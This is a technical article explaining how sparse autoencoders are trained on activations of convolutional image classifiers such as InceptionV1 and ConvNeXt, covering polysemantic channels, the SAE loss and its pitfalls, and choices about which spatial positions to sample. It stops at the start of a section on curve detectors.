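# Sparse autoencoders trained on convolutional network activations

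## Convolutional feature maps and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle or a patch of fur, whereas the larger network's own units often respond to several unrelated things. Most SAE research concerns language models, but a smaller body of work applies the method to convolutional image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1, a network from 2014. InceptionV1 is an attractive test case because researchers had already spent thousands of hours describing its units one at a time, and a dictionary can be compared with those descriptions.

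### Convolution, channels and receptive fields

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each. A convolutional layer moves a small window across that grid. At every stop it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, the filter, and adds up the products and a constant. One filter therefore yields one number per position, which makes a new grid. A layer has many filters. The grid from one filter is a channel, and the stack of all channels is the layer's feature map, with a height, a width and a number of channels. In symbols, channel $c$ at position $p$ has the activation

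$$y_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{q}\sum_{j} w_{c,j}(q)\,x_j(p+q)\Big),$$

where $q$ runs over the places in the window, $j$ runs over the incoming channels, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $w$ do not depend on $p$. A channel is thus the same detector at every place in the image.

Many papers loosely call a channel a neuron, but a channel has a separate activation at each position in the feature map. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, each channel has 28 × 28 = 784 activations per image. The activations of all channels at one position form a position vector, which has 480 entries in mixed3b. Position vectors are the usual training samples for a dictionary, and how to choose among them is a separate question.

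The receptive field of a position is the part of the image on which its activations depend. It grows with depth because each window spans several positions of the layer below, and because some layers move their window two steps at a time, which spreads neighbouring positions further apart in the image. InceptionV1's first layer has a 7 × 7 pixel window. Two convolutions later the receptive field is 19 pixels wide, and along the widest path to mixed3b it is 91 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. From mixed4b on, the receptive field along the widest path covers the whole image, so late channels can respond to an entire dog, while early channels can detect only local patterns.

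### The layout of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet for a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. It opens with three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0 to conv2d2. Nine "mixed" layers follow, each of which runs four branches side by side on the same input:

- a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position;
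- a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a 3×3 convolution;
- a 1×1 reduction, then a 5×5 convolution;
- a 3×3 max pooling step, which keeps the largest nearby value of each channel, then a 1×1 convolution.

The layer joins the four outputs into one feature map. The design lets a layer handle patterns of several sizes at once.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooled |
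|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | | | | |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | | | | |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | | | | |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 |
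| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 |

The reductions save computation. In mixed3b, a 5×5 convolution directly from 256 channels to 96 would need 614,400 weights. Reducing the 256 channels to 32 first brings the total to about 85,000. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the remaining 7×7 grid, and a final linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into class scores. A ReLU follows every convolution, including the reductions, so all the activations in the table are zero or positive.

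In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of convolutions computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, with no parallel branches of different filter sizes. A feature map late in the network is therefore a running total of contributions from many earlier blocks. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, share this additive design. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a transformer's activations after any layer as the input plus the outputs of every component so far.

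### Finding out what a channel responds to

Two tools supply most of the descriptions of channels, and researchers use the same two on dictionary features.

Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, that activate a unit. They show how the unit behaves on the kind of input the network receives in practice, and they can cover the whole range from weak to strong activation. Looking only at the strongest examples is risky, because a unit can seem to represent one thing at high activations but respond to a mix of things at lower ones. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) therefore divides the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each.

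Feature visualization makes an image instead of finding one. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the problem as a formula,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$. It can equally be the activation of a group of units or of a dictionary feature. In practice one starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises $a$. Left to itself the procedure produces high-frequency static to which the network responds strongly but which resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, survey the remedies, such as jittering, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive.

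Dataset examples and optimized images each cover a weakness of the other. Dataset examples cannot separate what causes a unit to fire from what tends to be in the same photograph, whereas everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation. But optimization usually produces one extreme image, which may miss other things the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from channel 143 of mixed4a. The plain optimized image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggest the top of a dog's head. Optimizing several images together, with a penalty for resembling each other, produced some without eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and they included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

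### Polysemantic channels

Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization shows the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns, so Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, rejected the idea that the channel responds to some subtle property common to cats and cars. They call such a unit polysemantic.

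*Zoom In* opened the Circuits project, which tried to understand InceptionV1 by studying its channels, and the weights between them, one by one. This worked very well for some families of channels, most famously curve detectors, but polysemantic channels made it harder. If a channel with five unrelated meanings feeds another channel with five unrelated meanings, one set of weights has to serve 25 combinations of meanings. A strong positive weight might be there because wheels are evidence for cars, or because of any of the other 24 pairings, and inspecting the weight alone can't show which. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their programme and hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into pure features. Gorton, who returned to InceptionV1 four years later with SAEs, calls polysemantic channels a roadblock for the original project.

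The problem seems to get worse in deeper layers. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the pictures for layer mixed5b as mostly nonsensical collages, and the layer's channels as no longer seeming to match particularly meaningful ideas.

The favoured explanation for why training produces such channels is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. This is geometrically possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm if only a few features are present at any one place in an image. Olah and colleagues report an apparent example. Mixed4c contains a clean car detector, with positive weights for windows at the top of its field and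 wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such channel, and the car signal is instead spread over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear at the same place in a photograph.

That is only one circuit, and superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units alone do not prove it, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give a small counterexample. A network has a single on/off unit and must predict which of four equally likely patterns is present. If the unit fires only for pattern A, the network can identify the pattern with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about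 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two patterns, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed unit gives the lower loss, even though there is only one unit and nothing overlaps. InceptionV1 was trained with the same type of classification loss, so some of its mixed channels may have arisen this way.

Channels are still a reasonable starting point. ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel axes special among the directions in activation space. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer often look interpretable too, but less often than single channels do. A learned dictionary direction therefore has to do better than the channel it replaces, since even some random directions will look meaningful.

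### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE assumes that a position vector $x$ is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Some direct evidence supports this additivity. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball gives something close to its activations for a picture of both. However, the network was a vision transformer, not a convolutional network.

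In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, an encoder computes the strength of each dictionary feature,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

and a decoder adds the features back together,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the encoder vector that detects feature $i$, the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over many position vectors:

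$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the total feature activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the L1 penalty relative to the squared error.

A dictionary usually has more features than there are channels, and the ratio between the two is called the expansion factor. Gorton chose a factor of 8 for the 96 channels in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which gives a dictionary of 768 features. Infinitely many combinations of 768 feature values would fit the same 96 channel values, so recovering the right one requires a further condition, which is sparsity. If only a handful of the features can be nonzero, there may be just one combination that fits. Compressed sensing in signal processing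 relies on the same principle. Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation, whereas an SAE uses only a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in this besides speed, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network could never use, since it too has only multiplications and ReLUs to work with.

The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an SAE can bring the penalty close to zero without changing $\hat{x}$ by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ correspondingly long. The usual fix is to hold each $d_i$ at length 1. Gorton leaves the lengths free and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which also prevents the problem. Second, the penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 is present at strength $a$. The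 loss as a function of the SAE's estimate $f$ is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every active feature is therefore underestimated by $\lambda/2$, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappear.

The TopK variant does away with the penalty. The encoder computes $a = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$ as before, then keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

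If only the $k$ largest activations are kept for each sample, training minimizes squared error alone. This removes shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. But a patch of blank sky uses the same number of features as a crowded street. A batch version keeps the $Bk$ largest activations across $B$ samples, so complicated samples can use more than $k$ features and plain ones fewer.

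Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of activations, with one column per sample, as the product of a dictionary and a table of coefficients. Neither the dictionary nor the coefficients can have negative entries, so features cannot cancel each other out. NMF needs non-negative data, which the ReLUs of InceptionV1 provide. Barez and colleagues note that NMF does not explicitly encourage sparsity.

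### One activation, two readings

A layer with two channels can show the effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains three features with unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the position vector is (0.71, 0.71). The diagonal feature at strength 1 reconstructs this vector perfectly, as do the two axis features at strength 0.71 each, so the squared error is the same for both. The L1 penalty is 1 for the diagonal feature and about 1.41 for the pair. Blends of the two have penalties in between, so the minimum is the diagonal feature alone. The SAE therefore represents the vector with one fully active feature, while someone looking at the channels would see two partly active units and might call both polysemantic.

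Suppose a feature's decoder direction is (1, 0). An encoder vector equal to (1, 0) would wrongly give 0.71 on the input (0.71, 0.71), because the two overlap. An encoder vector of (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it gives 1 on the input (1, 0) and exactly 0 on (0.71, 0.71). This is why a feature's encoder vector and its decoder direction generally differ.

If the world instead contains only two causes, one for each channel, and both are present at strength 0.71, the vector and the arithmetic are the same. The SAE therefore still reports a single diagonal feature, which is now wrong. This can happen even if the diagonal is not in the dictionary at first. When the two causes often appear together, having the diagonal in the dictionary lowers the loss by $0.41\lambda$ on every such sample, so training will tend to move a spare feature there. *Attribution-Guided Distillation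 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "red triangle" as a typical result, where the SAE learns one feature for the conjunction instead of separate features for the independent factors "red" and "triangle". The standard loss does not penalize this blending. *MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes adding a penalty on any decoder direction that a second SAE can rebuild from a few simpler ones.

A related error arises when one feature implies another, as "dog fur" implies "fur". *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates it on synthetic data with four known directions at right angles and an SAE with exactly four features. The SAE recovers all four directions when they occur independently. But when one occurs only alongside another, the dictionary feature for the more specific direction takes on part of the general one, and the general feature does not fire whenever the specific one does. Reconstruction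 is still perfect, with one active feature instead of two. In the fur example, the "fur" feature would look like a good fur detector that fails on dogs for no apparent reason.

TopK drops the penalty, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that squared error alone is enough to cause mixing if $k$ is smaller than the number of features really present. Let $u$ and $v$ be true directions at right angles, and let the SAE have two features, of which it may use one at a time. If its features equal $u$ and $v$, every sample that contains both leaves an error of 1. Now tilt the feature for $u$ slightly, to $\alpha u + \beta v$ with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. The error on samples with $u$ alone rises from 0 to $\beta^2$, but the error on samples with both falls to $1 - 2\alpha\beta$. For a small tilt, the decrease is proportional to $\beta$ and the increase only to $\beta^2$, so some tilt always lowers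 the total error if $u$ and $v$ ever occur together.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice, partly because it is easy to be mistaken about the true features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a forum post, was meant to show SAEs composing colours with shapes in synthetic data. After a commenter worked through the mathematics, the author conceded that the true directions of variation in one dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not composed anything. The author had generated that data, whereas nobody knows the true directions for a layer of InceptionV1. The classical guarantees that a sparse dictionary is unique hold only when its directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and in the two-channel example the diagonal is at 45 degrees to both of its neighbours.

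## Using spatial positions as training samples

An SAE takes one vector at a time, but a convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors for every image. The usual solution is to treat each vector as a separate sample and ignore its position in the grid. For N images, a layer of height H and width W with C channels gives an array of N × H × W × C numbers. Merging the first three axes turns this array into a table of N × H × W rows, each containing the vector of length C from one position. A batch of 32 images at mixed3b becomes 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 rows of 480 numbers.

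In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) flatten feature maps in this way before applying NMF. They argue that because the network applies the same weights everywhere, the vectors at two positions describe two parts of the image in the same terms. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) does the same for an SAE on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional classifier. Its last feature map is 7 × 7 × 768, so each image yields 49 vectors. Sharma's software stores the channel axis first, so that axis has to move to the end before the flattening. Without that step, the result would still be 49 rows of 768 numbers, but each row would hold about sixteen channels at many positions instead of all the channels at one position.

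### The SAE as a pair of 1×1 convolutions

With the position $p$ written in, the encoder and decoder from the previous section become

$$f_i(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_{e,i} + \sum_c W_{e,ic}\,\big(x_c(p) - b_{d,c}\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c(p) = b_{d,c} + \sum_i f_i(p)\,d_{i,c}.$$

Each of these has the form of a 1×1 convolution, because the weights do not depend on $p$ and the sum includes no other position. An SAE for all of mixed3b with an expansion factor of 8 is therefore a 1×1 convolution from 480 channels to 3,840, a ReLU, and a 1×1 convolution back to 480. TopK adds a selection step between the two convolutions, but it also processes each position separately. The batch version of TopK is an exception during training, because whether a feature stays active then depends on the other samples in the batch.

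Running the encoder over a whole feature map gives each dictionary feature a 28 × 28 grid of activations, which researchers can lay over the image as a heatmap. Positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart, so shifting the image by 8 pixels shifts the heatmap by one cell, except near the borders. Smaller shifts have less predictable effects because earlier layers discard some positions.

The pattern that makes a cell bright may lie outside the corresponding 8-pixel square, because the activations there depend on a region up to 91 pixels wide. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear example. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The board here is 10 × 10, and the network keeps a 10 × 10 feature map that matches it square for square. Some dictionary features that tracked the targets were active one square away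 from them. A constant offset like this doesn't impair the network, because a 3×3 filter in the next step can weight a neighbouring square as easily as the central one. But someone who judged such a feature only by whether its heatmap covers the target would wrongly reject it.

### Patterns that span several positions

Because $f_i(p)$ depends only on $x(p)$, a dictionary feature can represent an arrangement of things at different positions only if the layer has already encoded that arrangement in a single position vector. Suppose a layer has one direction for windows and another for wheels, and a car produces the window direction at one position and the wheel direction at the position below. The SAE cannot learn "window above wheel" from this car because the window and the wheel are in separate rows of the training table.

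When an SAE trains on all positions, the spatial arrangement of the position vectors should not affect the dictionary it learns. Randomly reassembling the vectors from every feature map in the training set into new maps would give the same training samples in a different order, and training shuffles the samples anyway.

How much this matters depends on how much spatial structure the layer has already combined at each position. In mixed3b, neighbouring receptive fields share 83 of their 91 pixels along the axis between them. A curve 60 pixels long can fit inside the field of a single position, and the layer's filters may have combined its parts there. The mixed4c car detector, by contrast, responds to windows above wheels. An SAE on the layer below would probably list the windows and the wheels separately. The convolution weights between the layers encode their arrangement, and a dictionary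 for a single layer does not contain those weights.

Large uniform regions cause a related problem. If grass covers 400 positions, the grass feature is active 400 times, and the L1 penalty applies to each activation separately. Sparsity here means that few features are active at each position, so an image can still have thousands of nonzero activations.

An SAE with a 3×3 encoder and decoder would take nine neighboring position vectors as input (4,320 numbers in mixed3b) and could learn "window above wheel" directly. It would need nine times as many weights as a single-position SAE with the same number of features. It would also tend to learn several shifted copies of patterns smaller than 3×3, unless training shared them across positions.

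Sharma's experiments on photographs of aircraft suggest that the restriction matters even in a final layer. To test whether the classifier depends on a feature, Sharma set the feature to zero either at its single strongest position or at all 49 positions, then passed the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network. In a parallel test, Sharma blurred either one image patch or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it. Sharma concluded that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several positions and several features, and lists coarse localization among the method's limitations. Even a correct bright cell may therefore be only part of the evidence the classifier uses.

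### Gorton's recipe for the early layers

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images. At 784 positions per image, mixed3b alone yields about a billion position vectors, which would take up nearly 2 terabytes at 4 bytes per number. Gorton instead took 10 positions from each image, about 1.3% of those in mixed3b, which gave about 13 million vectors. Gorton shuffled these and trained the SAE for around 500 passes, until it had processed 5 billion vectors, counting repeats.

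Ten positions cover a much smaller share of the first layers' larger grids. The L1 coefficients and expansion factors below are Gorton's defaults, and the other columns follow from each layer's size.

| Layer | Channels used | Positions per image | Share sampled | L1 coefficient | Expansion factor | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 12,544 | 0.08% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 3,136 | 0.32% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 256 |
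| conv2d2 | 192 | 3,136 | 0.32% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 128 (3×3 branch) | 784 | 1.3% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 96 (5×5 branch) | 784 | 1.3% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 768 |

Counting active features is a better way to compare the sparsity of the five dictionaries than comparing their coefficients, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the activations and on how the loss is calculated. If every activation in a layer were ten times larger, the squared error would grow a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so the same coefficient would push features towards zero only a tenth as hard. Sharma's coefficient of 0.01 looks much larger than Gorton's, but Sharma's loss averages the squared error over 768 channels and the penalty over 8,192 features. With sums instead of averages, as in the previous section's formula, the equivalent coefficient is 0.01 × 768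 / 8,192, or about 0.0009.

### Sampling in proportion to magnitude

Gorton picked the ten positions with probability proportional to the magnitude of their activations. Most positions in InceptionV1, such as those on backgrounds, produce small activations, and Gorton wanted to avoid using much computation on them.

For example, suppose an object covers 84 of an image's 784 positions, and activations have magnitude 10 at those positions and 1 at the other 700. Sampling positions uniformly would take 84 / 784 = 10.7% of the samples from the object. With sampling in proportion to magnitude, the object's positions have a total weight of 840 and the background's have 700, so 840 / 1,540 = 54.5% of the samples would come from the object.

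Sampling by magnitude cuts the background's share from 89.3% to 45.5%, so a feature for smooth sky or blurred grass gets about half as many training examples. Faint versions of foreground patterns are also sampled less often, since a low-contrast curve produces small activations too. The effect on the dictionary is probably smaller than the effect on the sample, because squared error already gives large vectors more weight. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, the 84 strong positions would already account for 92% of the squared error under even sampling, compared with 99% under sampling by magnitude.

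Measured frequencies change more. A feature that is active at every background position and nowhere else has a true frequency of 89.3% but a measured frequency of 45.5% in the sample. A feature active at half of the object's positions has a true frequency of 5.4% and a measured one of 27.3%. Counting how often features fire in the training sample therefore overstates the frequency of object features and understates that of background features. Some features counted as "dead" may just be specific to low-magnitude positions. Weighting each sample by $M/m$ corrects the error, where $m$ is the magnitude at the sampled position and $M$ is the sum of magnitudes over its image. It is simpler to run the trained SAE over complete feature maps, which takes only two 1×1 convolutions, and count there.

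### Other ways of choosing positions

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) goes further and keeps only the ten vectors with the largest norm in each image, again to save computation on backgrounds. The SAEs cover mixed4a to mixed4e, where ten positions are 5% of the 14 × 14 grid. They use TopK with 32 active features and an expansion factor of 16, and each was trained on about a billion vectors.

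In the made-up image, this rule would take all ten samples from the object and none from the background. Reweighting can't correct this, because it only adjusts positions that were sampled. The rule also harms heatmaps more than Gorton's scheme does. Because TopK uses all 32 features even on empty sky, the trained SAE reconstructs the sky using features learned from the most strongly activating parts of other images. Its heatmaps are therefore most trustworthy where the activations are large.

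*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) is a precedent for even sampling in InceptionV1. It maps the network's typical activations using one random position from each of a million images. According to the article, such a map can show only activations in the sampled data. A dictionary has the same limitation, and its data depend on the choice of positions as well as images.

Taufeeque and colleagues had less reason to select positions, because a Sokoban board has 100 squares, an empty square can matter as much as a box, and each position vector has only 32 entries. They trained SAEs on individual squares, trying expansion factors of 16, 32 and 64 and between 4 and 16 active features. They kept the SAEs that explained over 90% of the variance and had features they could interpret by eye. The network's own channels matched the game's concepts at least as well as the SAE features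 did.

### One vector per image, or per crop

Some researchers average each channel over the whole grid first, so that an image supplies a single vector. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, did this for a ResNet50, where they compared several dictionary methods, an SAE among them. If every position vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, then the average is a sum of the same directions:

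$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_p x(p) \approx b_d + \sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_p f_i(p)\Big)\, d_i .$$

The average over positions is a much less sparse sum of features than the vector at a single position. If an image has eight regions, and each region uses five features that appear nowhere else, every position vector has 5 active features but the average has 40. This makes the right combination harder to recover. Averaging also weakens the features of small objects. A feature with strength 10 at only one of 784 positions has a strength of 0.013 in the average.

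Averaging makes more sense at the very end of a network. InceptionV1's classifier receives nothing except the 1,024 channel averages, so an SAE on that vector misses nothing that the classifier can use. Common ResNets have the same design. *SALVE* (2025) describes an SAE on the 512 averages of a ResNet-18, and Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, include a ResNet among the networks whose final image embeddings they decompose. Some spatial information remains recoverable even then. For an encoder vector $w$,

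$$w \cdot \bar{x} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_p w \cdot x(p),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the averaged vector, so each position's contribution to a feature is known exactly. But the ReLU acts only on the total. The contributions can be positive in one place and negative in another, and nothing in training encourages them to be sparse across the image.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply NMF to activations from image crops, a middle course between using single spatial positions and whole images. To explain a class, they take random crops from the images that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. They enlarge each crop to the full input size, run it through the network, and average the resulting feature map. Each training vector therefore describes a region of the input image, so a crop that contains a whole wheel gives one vector for the wheel. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular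 segments and filled the surroundings with a constant value, which could introduce artefacts. Fel and colleagues argue that crops are safer because networks now commonly see them during training.

Enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels makes everything in it 3.5 times bigger, so different channels may activate than on the original photograph. Cropping also removes the surrounding image. Averaging still discards the spatial arrangement within the crop, except for what the vectors at single positions encode.

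*CRAFT* also criticizes Zhang's method of factorizing position vectors, saying that it would treat grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. Flattening gives no reason to expect this, because the rows of the table carry no coordinates and identical vectors get identical coefficients wherever they come from. The two patches of grass can be treated as different concepts only if the layer represents them differently, perhaps because one borders the sky and the other borders the edge of the picture.

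### Neighbours and borders

Neighbouring positions have mostly overlapping receptive fields, so the 784 vectors from one image carry much less information than 784 independent samples. For estimating an average, $n$ samples with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.3 within an image, ten positions would be equivalent to 2.7 independent samples and all 784 to only 3.3. Real correlations fall with distance, so the formula underestimates how much widely spaced positions add, but it shows why it is better to take a few positions from many images than many positions from a few. Picking the ten positions with the largest norms probably loses part of this benefit, since they will often be neighbours on the same object.

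The overlap also affects testing. If the test set were a random tenth of all the vectors, most test vectors would have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the reconstruction would look better than it is. Sharma avoids this by splitting the images into training, validation and test sets before extracting any vectors.

Positions near the border are treated differently from the rest because InceptionV1 fills in zeros where a filter's window extends past the edge of the grid. The effect spreads inwards with each layer. Along the widest path to mixed3b, only about the central 17 × 17 positions, a little over a third of the total, have receptive fields entirely inside the image. The padding will affect most of the others only slightly, as the outer parts of a receptive field usually have little influence. The outermost ring is the most affected, and its share of positions grows with depth,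 from 14% in mixed3b to 27% in mixed4a and 49% in mixed5b.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* leaves out positions near the edges for this reason. This discards little data in an early layer, but in mixed5b it would remove half. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the Sokoban network an extra input channel, with ones around the outside of the board and zeros inside, to keep edge effects from disrupting the network. InceptionV1 has no such channel, so an SAE trained on all its positions may devote some features to the padding. These features should be easy to recognise, since their heatmaps would show activation along the same edge in image after image.

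Padding may also help explain an observation by Bozoukov, who reports features in mixed4b and mixed4c that seem to respond only to animals on one side of the picture, or only to animals facing one way. A filter can easily distinguish left-facing from right-facing heads. A preference for one side of the picture is harder to explain, because without borders a convolution responds in the same way wherever the animal is. These features may use the padding to detect position, or they may respond to an animal on one side of their own very large receptive fields, which the examples make look like a preference for one side of the picture. Sliding one animal across a plain background would help to decide, because in the second case the heatmap would move with the animal until the heatmap reached the edge of the picture.

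### One branch or the whole layer

A researcher also has to choose which channels to include in the vector. Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, again to save computation, and also on a guess that each feature would appear only in the branch with the smallest filter able to detect it. At a fixed expansion factor, the number of weights in an SAE grows with the square of the number of channels, so an SAE for all 480 channels of mixed3b needs 25 times as many weights as one for the 96 channels of its 5×5 branch.

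Gorton trained SAEs on the whole layer and found that the guess was wrong for many features, which often combine channels from several branches. An SAE trained on one branch receives only part of each such feature, and different features can have identical parts in that branch. Suppose a layer has three channels, the chosen branch contains only the first, and two features have directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). In the full layer they are easy to tell apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.36. In the branch both are simply 0.6, and no dictionary could separate them. The branch SAE would learn one feature with two meanings, which is the problem SAEs are supposed to solve.

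Gorton argues that this does not invalidate the features found in the branch. That seems right, especially for curve detectors, which are among the features most concentrated there. But if a feature in a dictionary trained on the branch responds to a mix of things, that is weak evidence that the whole layer mixes them. Bozoukov trained on whole layers for this reason.

### Recipes for ConvNeXt and ResNet

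The final feature maps of newer classifiers are small enough to make sampling unnecessary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) train on all 49 positions of a ConvNeXt map for every ImageNet image. They make 50 passes over the data, each with over 60 million vectors. Their study also includes a ResNet50. Each dictionary has five times as many features as the map has channels, or 10,240 for ConvNeXt. They standardize the activations entry by entry before training, which prevents a few channels with large values from dominating the squared error.

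Their main concern is that an SAE can learn a substantially different dictionary when only the random seed changes. They saw a similar trend after altering as little as 5% or 10% of the dataset, which suggests that a different sample of positions could also change which features appear. Their remedy makes the dictionary depend more explicitly on the sample. They group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with a small deviation allowed. Under that constraint, leaving out background positions would reduce the training examples for background features and could also remove the cluster centres needed to build them.

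Olson and colleagues use far less data, with one embedding per image and three passes through ImageNet. They compare ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs (which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strongly) at expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. Sharma fine-tunes ConvNeXt-Tiny on 10,000 aircraft photographs, subtracts the mean activation, and trains the SAE for 100 passes on the training split, which is 80% of the photographs. The numbers of distinct vectors and most of the totals in the table are calculated from the number of images, positions and passes.

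| Source | Network and layer | Vectors per image | Distinct vectors | Features | Vectors processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, 5×5 branch of mixed3b | 10, by magnitude | 13 million | 768 | 5 billion |
| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, mixed4a | 10, largest norms | 13 million | 8,192 | 1 billion |
| Fel and colleagues | ConvNeXt, 7×7 map | 49, all | 63 million | 10,240 | 3.1 billion |
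| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, final map | 49, all | 392,000 | 8,192 | 39 million |
| Olson and colleagues | ResNet, final embedding | 1 | 1.2 million | 8 to 32 per channel | 3.6 million |

Gorton's mixed3b dictionary had about 17,000 distinct training vectors per feature, and Sharma's had 48. Sharma's vectors are also less varied than independent samples would be, because each photograph supplies 49 of them. With so little data per feature, some of Sharma's features may describe particular aircraft in the training set more than how the network represents aircraft in general.

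## Tests with drawn curves and the gaps they revealed

The 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains the best-understood units in InceptionV1, ten channels that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and others in the Circuits project tested these channels with computer-drawn curves and found orientations that none of the ten covered well. Four years later Gorton ran the same kind of test on SAE features from that branch and found features for several of these orientations.

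### Ten channels for one shape

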